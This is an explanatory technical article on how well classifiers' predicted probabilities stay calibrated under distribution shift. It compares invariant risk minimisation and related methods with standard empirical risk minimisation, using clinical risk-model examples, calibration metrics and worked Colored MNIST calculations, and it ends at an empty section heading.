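# Calibration of predicted probabilities under distribution shift: invariant training compared with empirical risk minimisation

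## Predicted probabilities, shifted data and two ways of training a classifier

A probabilistic classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a case belongs to a certain class. Doctors often act on that number directly. Those who follow NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), the English guideline on preventing heart attacks and strokes, offer a statin to people whose ten-year risk is estimated at 10% or more. The QRISK3 tool computes this risk from the patient's record.

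Decisions based on a threshold of this kind depend on the size of each score as well as on how the scores rank patients. If a software fault halved every score, the riskiest patients would still rank highest, but everyone with a true risk between 10% and 20% would fall below the threshold and not be offered treatment. The most common measure of performance, the AUROC, is the probability that a random patient who develops the disease ranks above a random patient who does not. It depends only on the ranking, so the fault would not change it.

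Van Calster and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a study that tested two cardiovascular risk models on two million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110.

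### Calibration and sharpness

The property that NICE Framingham lacked is calibration. Write X for the features of a case, Y for its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and f(X) for the predicted probability. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use the standard definition: f is calibrated on a distribution P if, for every value a that f produces,

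$$E_P[\,Y \mid f(X) = a\,] = a.$$

Since Y is 0 or 1, the left-hand side is the share of positives among the cases that received the prediction a. For example, 30% of the patients with a prediction of 30% should have the event.

Calibration is defined over groups, so a calibrated model can give individuals the wrong risk. If half the patients with a prediction of 10% had full records implying a risk of 5% and the other half had records implying 15%, the model would still be calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" for the stricter property of a correct risk for every combination of predictor values, which they regard as utopian.

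Calibration is also easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Where 7% of patients die, a model that assigns 7% to everybody is perfectly calibrated. But a doctor couldn't use it to decide whom to treat, and a threshold of 10% would select no one. A useful classifier needs sharpness as well, meaning predictions that separate cases from one another and move towards 0 or 1 as far as the features allow.

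### Environments and the ways they differ

Calibration is defined relative to a distribution P, so a model can be calibrated on one distribution and badly miscalibrated on another. An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a period of years or a make of scanner. Developers train a model on a few environments and then use it in others. Data from the training environments are called in-distribution, and data from any other environment are called out-of-distribution. The difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift, which has three basic forms.

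In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common causes. In the earlier example, the model predicts 10% for a group in which half the patients have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 15%. If the higher-risk patients are the older ones, then at a hospital where older patients make up four in five of the group, the observed rate becomes 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%. The model now underestimates the group's risk, although nobody's individual risk has changed. It would have stayed calibrated if it had predicted each patient's risk correctly.

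Label shift is a change in the base rate, the share of positive cases P(Y), while positive and negative cases each look the same as before. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* reports an example. The model ranked patients fairly well on new data, but its predictions were consistently too high or too low because dengue was less or more common there than in the training data. A change in the base rate multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which changes the probabilities but not their order. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, define "event rate shift" a little differently, as a change in the intercept of a logistic model, but it affects each patient's risk in the same way. In their simulated populations, raising the intercept by 0.9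 increases the event rate from roughly 10% to roughly 20%. Each patient's odds are multiplied by e^0.9, or about 2.5, so a risk of 10% becomes about 21%.

The third form is concept shift, where P(Y | X) changes, so the same features imply a different risk. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) mentions a sepsis model from the records company Epic. The model's performance fell in an outside evaluation, at least in part because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully than the developers had. The same patient record could count as positive under one definition and negative under the other.

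A new site usually differs in more than one of these respects. For example, the chest X-ray test in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) combines changes in scanner, prevalence and patient population.

### What standard training rewards

Most classifiers come out of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from all training environments and looks for the model with the lowest average loss. With n cases in total, of which n_e come from environment e,

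$$f_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \arg\min_f \; \sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\, R_e(f).$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a single case and R_e(f) is the average loss within environment e. The second form shows that ERM weights environments by their size and makes no other use of which environment a case came from.

For classification the loss is usually cross-entropy, −log f(x) for a positive case and −log(1 − f(x)) for a negative one. Consider a group of cases that all receive the prediction p, and let q be the true share of positives among them. Their average loss is

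$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. If a model assigns 30% to a group in which 20% are positive, its loss on that group is 0.526, and correcting the prediction to 20% brings the loss down to 0.500. Miscalibration therefore always leaves some avoidable loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove the exact statement, which holds for any strictly proper loss (one whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability): a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss.

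Training achieves this only if the model family can make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues construct a one-feature problem in which negatives are spread evenly between −3 and 1 and positives evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability is exactly 50% where the ranges overlap and 0% or 100% elsewhere. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the one that minimises cross-entropy is badly miscalibrated. Neural networks are flexible enough to make the correction, but they can still be miscalibrated when they memorise a small training set, because a low loss on the training cases then no longer implies a low loss on fresh cases from the same source. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated and newer models, trained on massive datasets, often are not.

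This argument applies to the distribution over which the loss is averaged. In it, q is the share of positives among the training cases that receive the prediction p. That share may be different at another hospital, and the training objective does not depend on the other hospital's share. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), for example, a network calibrated on two collections of digit images had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of under 2 percentage points on those collections and about 16 points on a third.

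The usual remedy is to recalibrate on local data. Elayan and colleagues cite APACHE III-j, an American model for predicting death in intensive care, which overestimated Japanese patients' risk more than twofold and predicted better after recalibration on Japanese records. But a hospital has to collect outcomes before it can recalibrate, and until then it uses the wrong probabilities. This is why researchers are interested in training models whose probabilities are calibrated at a new hospital from the start.

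### Training for invariance

ERM pools the data, which discards the information about where each case came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that this information shows which relations are stable. Wald and colleagues use lung cancer as an example. Smoking raises the risk in much the same way at every hospital. The marks that technicians leave on X-rays may also correlate with cancer, but that correlation depends on local habits. Suppose a classifier that relies on the marks assigns a 90% probability of cancer to a group of patients drawn equally from two hospitals, and that 85% of those at one hospital and 95% of those at the other have cancer. The pooled rate is 90%, so the classifier is calibrated on the pooled data but wrong at both hospitals, and no change to the 90% figure would reduce the pooled loss.

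Invariant training penalises a model for relying on relations that differ in this way between training environments. The main objectives go about it differently:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for internal features on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment; in practice people use an approximation called IRMv1.
- VREx, from Krueger and colleagues (2020), *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, adds a penalty on the variance of the loss across environments.
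- Distribution matching makes the internal features look alike across environments, either by aligning their statistics, as in Sun and Saenko's *Deep CORAL* (2016), or by training them to defeat a second network that tries to tell the environments apart, as in Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group; it aims at worst-case robustness and does not look for invariant features.

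ERM needs only cases and their outcomes. IRM, VREx and GroupDRO also need to know the environment or group of each training case, though not of the cases they later predict. Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO also needs strong regularisation in large networks to give its full benefit, because a network that fits its training data perfectly has no worse-performing group in that data to improve. Distribution matching compares features, which does not require outcomes, as Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. It can therefore use unlabelled cases from the target site, where these exist. *Deep CORAL* and the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues were both designed for that situation.

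There is a theoretical reason to expect invariance to give better probabilities. A classifier is invariant if a given output corresponds to the same rate of positives in every training environment. Wald and colleagues prove that a single function applied to the outputs of such a classifier can calibrate it in all those environments, and that a classifier calibrated in each of them is invariant. They need stronger assumptions to extend the result to unseen environments. A linear classifier on Gaussian features must give unstable features zero weight if it is calibrated in every training environment, the base rate is fixed, and there are more than twice as many sufficiently varied environments as unstable features. Their setting also excludes any direct effect of the environment on the outcome, so it does not cover a hospital with its own definition of sepsis.

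There are also concrete reasons to doubt that invariant training helps. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) notes that a model overconfident by the same amount in every environment is still invariant, so invariance does not guarantee calibration. Krueger and colleagues do not expect IRM to improve on ERM when only the inputs shift. They also point out that adversarial matching pushes a model towards the same average prediction in every environment, which is a mistake when the base rate differs. Their own method, which equalises the loss across environments, can make predictions equally bad everywhere when some environments are noisier than others. More generally, Lasko and colleagues worry that unstable patterns may be so common in clinical data that a model would lose much of its predictive power without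 them.

Any gain on new data also has to be weighed against changes in performance on the original data. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers with other calibration methods and found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in-distribution. Researchers are still comparing the invariant and robust objectives with standard training, most recently in the 540 runs of *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026). A hospital would want to know from such comparisons whether any of these objectives gives better probabilities for its patients than ERM does when none of the labelled training data came from that hospital.

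## How calibration is measured

Comparing training methods on calibration requires a metric for the distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 metrics and estimates that researchers have recently added about ten a year. A small example is enough to work through the main ones. A model gives 800 of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of an event and the other 200 a 60% risk. The event occurs in 120 of the 800 (15%) and 100 of the 200 (50%), so the model underestimates the low risks and overestimates the high ones.

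### Reliability diagrams and binned errors

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the observed event rate on the vertical axis and the predicted probability on the horizontal axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The example gives one point above the diagonal, at (0.10, 0.15), and one below it, at (0.60, 0.50). Most models rarely give two patients exactly the same probability, so analysts sort the predictions into bins and plot the event rate of each bin. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's mean prediction rather than the bin's centre, because the predictions may cluster near one edge.

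The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance of these points from the diagonal, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert .$$

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, ȳ_b their event rate and p̄_b their mean prediction. In the example, ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the weighted average gap between the bins' mean predictions and event rates is 6 percentage points.

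ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Most papers use bins of equal width, which can leave some of them nearly empty. The alternative is to put equal numbers of cases in each bin. If an analyst sorts the 1,000 patients by prediction and splits them into two bins of 500, the first bin contains only patients with a prediction of 10% and has a gap of 0.05. The second contains the remaining 300 patients with a prediction of 10% and all 200 with a prediction of 60%. Its mean prediction is 0.30 and its event rate, if the events are spread evenly, is 0.29. ECE falls to 0.03 because underestimates and overestimates cancel inside the second bin.

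With more than two classes there is also a choice of which probabilities to check. Top-label ECE uses only the probability of the most likely class (the confidence) and compares it with the share of correct predictions (the accuracy). *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes both this convention and the two-class one used above. Class-wise ECE treats each of the K classes in turn as the event and averages the results:

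$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{kb}}{n}\,\lvert \bar y_{kb}-\bar p_{kb}\rvert .$$

Adaptive calibration error, which Yoshida and Naganuma report alongside ECE, uses the same formula with equal-count bins, so every bin has weight 1/B. In the example, five bins of 200 patients would give (4 × 0.05 + 0.10)/5 = 0.06. The strictest definition of calibration requires the whole vector of class probabilities to be right at once. Binning is of little use for this definition because the number of bins needed to cover all combinations of probabilities grows very quickly with the number of classes.

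### Clinical measures

Medical statisticians usually start with calibration-in-the-large, which compares the mean prediction with the overall event rate. In the example, the model predicts 200 events (a mean of 0.20) and 220 occur (a rate of 0.22), so the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E ratio) is 1.1.

Two further measures come from fitting a logistic regression to the model's own output. Write logit(p) for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit

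$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + b\,\mathrm{logit}\,f(X).$$

The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It is 0.16 in the example, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk on average. The calibration slope is the value of b when the regression estimates both a and b. The predictions have log-odds of −2.20 and 0.41, while the observed rates have log-odds of −1.73 and 0, so the slope is 1.73/2.60 = 0.67. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

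A model can rank patients well and still score poorly on these measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women examined after its development, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 and a slope of 0.93, but its O:E ratio was 1.23, meaning that 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted.

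Intercept and slope can also have their ideal values when the model is miscalibrated. For example, if three equally large groups have predictions of 20%, 50% and 80% and event rates of 25%, 40% and 85%, the regression returns an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of 1, although the average absolute gap between prediction and event rate is 6.7 percentage points. A straight line on the log-odds scale can't capture errors that change sign twice.

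The integrated calibration index (ICI) avoids both the straight line and the bins. The analyst fits a smooth curve ĉ to the outcomes, typically with a local regression called LOESS, and averages its distance from the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ICI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert \hat c(p_i)-p_i\rvert .$$

*Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* also defines E50 and E90, the median and the 90th percentile of the distances that the ICI averages. Any curve through both points of the 1,000-patient example gives an ICI of 0.06, an E50 of 0.05 and an E90 of 0.10.

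Guo and colleagues use absolute calibration error, a variant of the ICI that replaces LOESS with logistic regression. This error is also 0.06 for the 1,000 patients. For the three groups, a logistic fit on the log-odds scale would give zero. Papers abbreviate both this measure and adaptive calibration error as ACE, so ACE values from different papers are comparable only if they refer to the same measure.

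### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. In the group with a prediction of 10%, the 120 patients with the event contribute 0.9² each and the other 680 contribute 0.1² each. Adding the second group in the same way and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.156. If all cases within a bin have the same prediction, the score splits exactly into three parts:

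$$\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Here ȳ is the overall event rate, and the example gives 0.004 − 0.0196 + 0.1716 = 0.156. Reliability is the amount that miscalibration adds to the score. Resolution is the amount subtracted for separating patients into groups whose event rates differ. Uncertainty is the score of a model that predicts ȳ for everyone. It is 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.0099 when 1% do, so a lower Brier score at a second hospital may only mean that the disease is rarer there. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this by dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.09 here.

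Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called log loss or cross-entropy, averages 0.491 over the 1,000 patients. Replacing the predictions with the observed rates of 15% and 50% would lower it to 0.477, so miscalibration accounts for 0.014 of the loss. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that every proper loss splits in this way into a calibration error and a remainder that no recalibration can remove. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If a model gives a patient a risk of 0.01% and the patient has the event, that case adds 9.2 to the sum of log losses, while a single case can add at most 1 to the sum of squared errors.

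### Bias in small samples

All these calculations took the observed rates at face value, but a small bin measures a rate only roughly. Suppose that a bin holds 50 patients, that each has a true risk of 10%, and that the model correctly predicts 10%. The gap is zero only if exactly five have the event, which happens in 18% of samples. With four or six events the gap is 0.02, and with three or seven it is 0.04. The average over all possible samples is 0.033. The normal approximation, which is common in correction formulas, gives almost the same value:

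$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}} = 0.798 \times 0.0424 = 0.034.$$

ECE adds up absolute values, so chance gaps in different bins do not cancel. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 500 patients in ten equal bins, with risks of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, has an expected ECE of about 0.045. This bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the bin size, so halving it would take 2,000 patients.

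*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the bias is most severe for perfectly calibrated models. Chance makes a large true gap in a bin look smaller about as often as larger, but when the true gap is zero, any chance deviation adds to the measured error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias can also differ between two models on the same test set. If a model predicts the correct risk for fifty patients, the average measured gap is 0.056 when that risk is 50%, but only 0.015 when it is 2%. A training method that moves predictions towards the middle of the scale can therefore make a model appear less calibrated on a small test set even if it is not.

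*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found equal-count bins more accurate than equal-width bins for every binned estimator it examined. It also proposes a "sweep" that keeps adding bins as long as the event rate rises from each bin to the next. The sweep worked better than subtracting the estimated bias when models were miscalibrated, but worse when they were perfectly calibrated.

For squared gaps, the excess from sampling noise is easy to subtract. Its expected value in a bin is the variance of the bin's event rate, which ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1) estimates without bias. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses an estimator with a correction of this kind to build an interval for the squared error. For absolute gaps, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* estimates the excess by drawing random event rates around the observed ones, a method it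 describes as a heuristic. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral that is faster to compute.

Another check is to simulate outcomes from the model's own probabilities and recompute ECE, which gives the score a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same predictions. For the 1,000 patients this score averages about 0.012, so the observed 0.06 is far more than noise alone would produce. Lane also describes the bootstrap, which estimates a measure's uncertainty by recomputing it on many resamples of the test set. Here a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.04 to 0.08. Resampling doesn't remove ECE's upward bias, because each resample adds its own noise.

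In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues avoid the upward bias by splitting the test data. They fit a recalibration function on one part and use it to classify each prediction in the other part as too low or too high. For the absolute error, they average outcome minus prediction where the prediction is classified as too low, and prediction minus outcome where it is classified as too high. If the function classifies both groups in the 1,000-patient example correctly, the estimate is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. If it misclassifies the second group, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. Such errors can only lower the expected value, so the method gives a lower bound on average.

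To compare V-ECE with other estimators, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 two-class models and drew new outcomes from known probabilities, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit the calibration curve and measure the gaps on the same cases overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials. The split-sample versions, which use separate cases for the two steps, did so in 13% to 34%. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with default V-ECE in accuracy, and estimators that reuse the same cases were better at ranking models by absolute error. V-ECE had a clear lead only with three or more classes.

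Equal-count bins are therefore still a reasonable way to compare models on a yes-or-no clinical outcome with a test set of a few thousand patients. A split-sample estimate is more useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated at all. This benchmark is weaker evidence about models that a distribution shift has badly miscalibrated, because most of its two-class models were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012.

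### One name for different quantities

Two papers can also report different values of "ECE" for the same predictions. A similar difference appears within *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, which compares saved versions of image classifiers. For models trained with VREx on OfficeHome, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes, the ECE (multiplied by 100) is 2.77 in one table and 13.72 in another. The predictions are almost the same, with an accuracy of 57.4% in one table and 57.6% in the other, and a log loss of about 1.93 in both.

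The higher number is ordinary top-label ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The lower one uses soft bins and squared gaps:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{W_b}{n}\,(\bar a_b-\bar u_b)^2, \qquad w_{ib}\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(u_i-\mu_b)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Each case i belongs partly to every bin. Its weight w_ib in bin b falls as its confidence u_i moves away from the bin's centre μ_b, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. W_b is the total weight in the bin, and ā_b and ū_b are the weighted accuracy and confidence. Squaring accounts for most of the difference between the two numbers. A gap of 0.137 becomes 0.019 when squared, or 1.9 when multiplied by 100, and unevenness among the gaps raises the average square further. The same calculation would turn the 6.0 in the 1,000-patient example into 0.4.

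Class-wise ECE moves in the opposite direction, from 2.92 with soft bins to 0.74 with ordinary ones. With 65 classes, most cases have a probability near zero for any given class, and their gaps are tiny. The ordinary version counts all these cases equally, whereas the soft version gives more weight to cases with a higher probability for the class. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* reports that the two sets of values are not comparable. The same caution applies to values from separate papers.

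The Brier score has a similar ambiguity. For several classes, Berta and colleagues sum the squared errors over all of them. Summing over both outcomes in the 1,000-patient example would give 0.312, twice the usual two-class value, which counts only one outcome.

### Rare outcomes

Top-label ECE can miss large errors when few patients have the disease. Suppose a model gives 900 patients a 10% risk of disease, and 45 of them (5%) have it. It gives another 100 patients a 90% risk, and 45 of them (45%) have it. The model predicts "no disease" for the first group and "disease" for the second, both with 90% confidence, so all 1,000 patients fall in the same bin. These predictions are correct for 855 patients in the first group and 45 in the second, so accuracy is also 90% and top-label ECE is zero. Yet more than half of the patients given a 90% risk are healthy. ECE computed on the probability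 of disease is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09.

Using the probability of disease prevents this kind of cancellation, but the many low-risk patients still dominate the average. In a population where 2% die, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0% has an ECE of 0.02. A model that gives everyone the base rate has an ECE of zero, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists this weakness among the common objections to ECE. For a rare outcome, the part of the calibration plot around the treatment threshold is more informative than any average over all patients.

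### Comparing training methods fairly

The same weakness affects comparisons between training methods. The table shows four measures for the 1,000 patients, calculated with the original predictions, with recalibrated predictions, and with the base rate predicted for every patient.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 0.06 | 0.156 | 0.491 | 0.66 |
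| 15% and 50% | 0 | 0.152 | 0.477 | 0.66 |
| 22% for everybody | 0 | 0.172 | 0.527 | 0.50 |

ECE alone ranks the constant prediction above the original model. The same problem occurred in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, where choosing the checkpoint with the lowest ECE selected an untrained network in 94% of OfficeHome runs. Invariant training is particularly prone to this problem because it makes models stop using some of their predictive features. A method with lower ECE and lower accuracy than ERM may have found more stable relations, or it may only be making vaguer predictions.

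The Brier score and log loss penalise vagueness, but they can improve while calibration gets worse if resolution rises enough. In the example, a method that raises resolution by 0.01 can double the reliability term from 0.004 to 0.008 and still improve its Brier score. A comparison therefore needs both the total score and its calibration part. Adjusting ECE for accuracy with a general formula would not work either. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical image models, found that higher accuracy went with better calibration for some methods and worse calibration for others.

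They also ranked calibration methods by ECE on the original data and again on shifted data. Across 30 pairs of rankings, the correlation averaged −0.06 and was never significantly positive. A method's advantage on the training hospitals is therefore poor evidence of an advantage elsewhere, so the comparison must use test data from environments that no method was trained on. It must also give results for each environment separately, because opposite errors at two hospitals cancel in the pooled data, as in the earlier example of technicians' marks on X-rays. Calibration in each of several environments is called multi-domain calibration.

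Measuring calibration requires a large enough test set. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 events for evaluating one model, and note that comparing the calibration of two models often takes more. Studies should test all methods on the same patients and report uncertainty intervals for the differences between them. They should also train each method several times, because a neural network's random starting weights affect its predicted probabilities. It also helps to report results after applying the same post-hoc recalibration to every method. If a simple adjustment fitted on held-out data from the training hospitals removes ERM's disadvantage at the new hospital, there is little reason to change the training method.

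For medical models, the final version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four items as essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predictions for patients with and without the event, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. With n patients and a treatment threshold t, net benefit is

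$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Suppose doctors treat everyone in the 1,000-patient example whose predicted risk is at least 12%. They treat the 200 patients with a prediction of 60%, half of them correctly, for a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.100 × 0.136 = 0.086. Treating all 1,000 patients would give 0.220 − 0.780 × 0.136 = 0.114. Using the model at this threshold is worse than treating everyone because it assigns 10% to 800 patients whose true rate is 15%. Recalibration would raise its net benefit to 0.114 without changing how it ranks the patients.

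## Coloured digits whose colour misleads at test time

Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is the simplest of the test problems and small enough to solve by hand. The task is to separate low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that recognises every digit correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. Every image is also either red or green. The colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment, so the colour that usually goes with "high" in training usually goes with "low" at test time. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the sizes as 30,000 images for each training environment and 10,000 for the test environment.

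*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the problem further by replacing the image with two bits, one for the shape (a low or a high digit) and one for the colour. Both labels are equally common, and for a given label the errors in the two bits are independent. The shape's relation to the label is the same everywhere, like that of smoking to lung cancer in the earlier example, while the colour's relation to the label varies, like that of the technicians' marks on the X-rays.

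### The probabilities that ERM learns

The two training environments are equally large, so in the pooled data the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. A flexible model trained with ERM outputs the pooled frequencies, which follow from Bayes' rule. If shape and colour point to the same class, the probability of that class is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.85}{0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15} = 0.944.$$

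If they point to different classes, the probability of the colour's class is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.85}{0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.15} = 0.654.$$

The model always predicts the label indicated by the colour, and the shape changes only its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data but not in either training environment. Where the colour is 90% reliable, the prediction is correct 96.4% of the time when shape and colour agree and 75.0% when they disagree, so the model is underconfident. Where the colour is 80% reliable, these rates fall to 92.3% and 57.1%, and the model is overconfident. The weighted average gap between predicted probability and true rate is 0.043 in both environments.

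A model that uses only the shape gives the shape's class a probability of 75%, which is correct in every environment. The table compares the two models at different levels of colour reliability, including an intermediate environment that is not in the original problem.

| Colour agrees with label | ERM accuracy | ERM ECE | ERM Brier score | Shape-only accuracy | Shape-only ECE | Shape-only Brier score |
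|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 90% | 0.043 | 0.083 | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |
| 80% (training) | 80% | 0.043 | 0.135 | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.128 | 0.186 | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |
| 10% (test) | 10% | 0.641 | 0.492 | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |

At test time the ERM model's accuracy is 10%, while its average confidence is 74%. Its Brier score is almost twice the 0.25 of a model that predicts 50% for every image. Post-hoc recalibration on the pooled training data would change nothing, because the model is already calibrated there. Even recalibration with labels from the test environment would help little if it preserved the order of the predictions, because the AUROC has dropped to 0.145, which means the model ranks most pairs of one positive and one negative image in the wrong order.

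The table also shows that the shape-only model, which ignores the colour, is 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate than ERM in the training environments. It has the better Brier score only when the reliability of the colour falls below about 70%. At 70%, ERM has clearly worse calibration, but its predictions are sharp enough to compensate. The advantage of invariance therefore depends on how much the unstable relation changes, and in Colored MNIST it changes very much.

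### The IRM problem and the IRMv1 penalty

IRM splits a model into features Φ(X) and a final classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the training problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

For log loss and squared error, the best classifier on given features outputs the true rate of positives for each feature value. The constraint therefore requires each feature value to have the same rate in every training environment. Shape meets this condition, with a rate of 75% in both environments. Shape and colour together do not, because the rate when they agree is 96.4% in one environment and 92.3% in the other.

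Solving the problem directly is hard, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in three steps. They first restricted w to linear functions. Then they fixed w at the number 1, because otherwise training could shrink the features and enlarge w to match, which makes the penalty vanish without changing any prediction. Finally they replaced the constraint with a penalty on the gradient of the loss at w = 1. The result is IRMv1:

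$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

Φ(x) is now a single number, the log-odds of the prediction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For log loss it is easy to work out what the penalty measures. Multiplying the log-odds s by w gives the probability σ(ws), where σ is the logistic function, and the derivative of the loss on one case with respect to w is (σ(ws) − y)s. At w = 1 the probability is the model's own prediction p, so the penalty in environment e is

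$$\Big( E_e\big[(p - Y)\,\mathrm{logit}\,p\,\big] \Big)^2 .$$

Log loss is convex in w, so the penalty is zero in an environment exactly when w = 1 is the multiplier of the log-odds that minimises the loss there. Temperature scaling, a common form of post-hoc recalibration, also multiplies all the log-odds by one number, so it could not lower the log loss of a model with zero penalty in any training environment. In terms of the clinical measures, a logistic regression of the outcome on such a model's log-odds, with the intercept fixed at 0, has a slope of 1 in each training environment.

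Calibration is a much stronger requirement than zero penalty. A model is calibrated in an environment if the average of p − Y is zero separately for each value of p. The penalty is zero if a single weighted average of p − Y over all values of p is zero, with the log-odds as weights, so errors at one value can cancel errors at another. Every model that is calibrated in an environment therefore has zero penalty there, but a model with zero penalty may not be calibrated.

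The ERM solution to the two-bit problem fails even the weaker requirement. Its gradient is −0.058 in the first training environment, where larger log-odds would reduce the loss, and +0.058 in the second, where smaller ones would. The IRMv1 penalty squares these gradients, making them very small, so λ has to be large to have an effect. The shape-only model has a log loss of 0.562, compared with 0.354 for ERM, and its IRMv1 objective is lower than ERM's only when λ exceeds about 62.

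### What calibration in every environment guarantees

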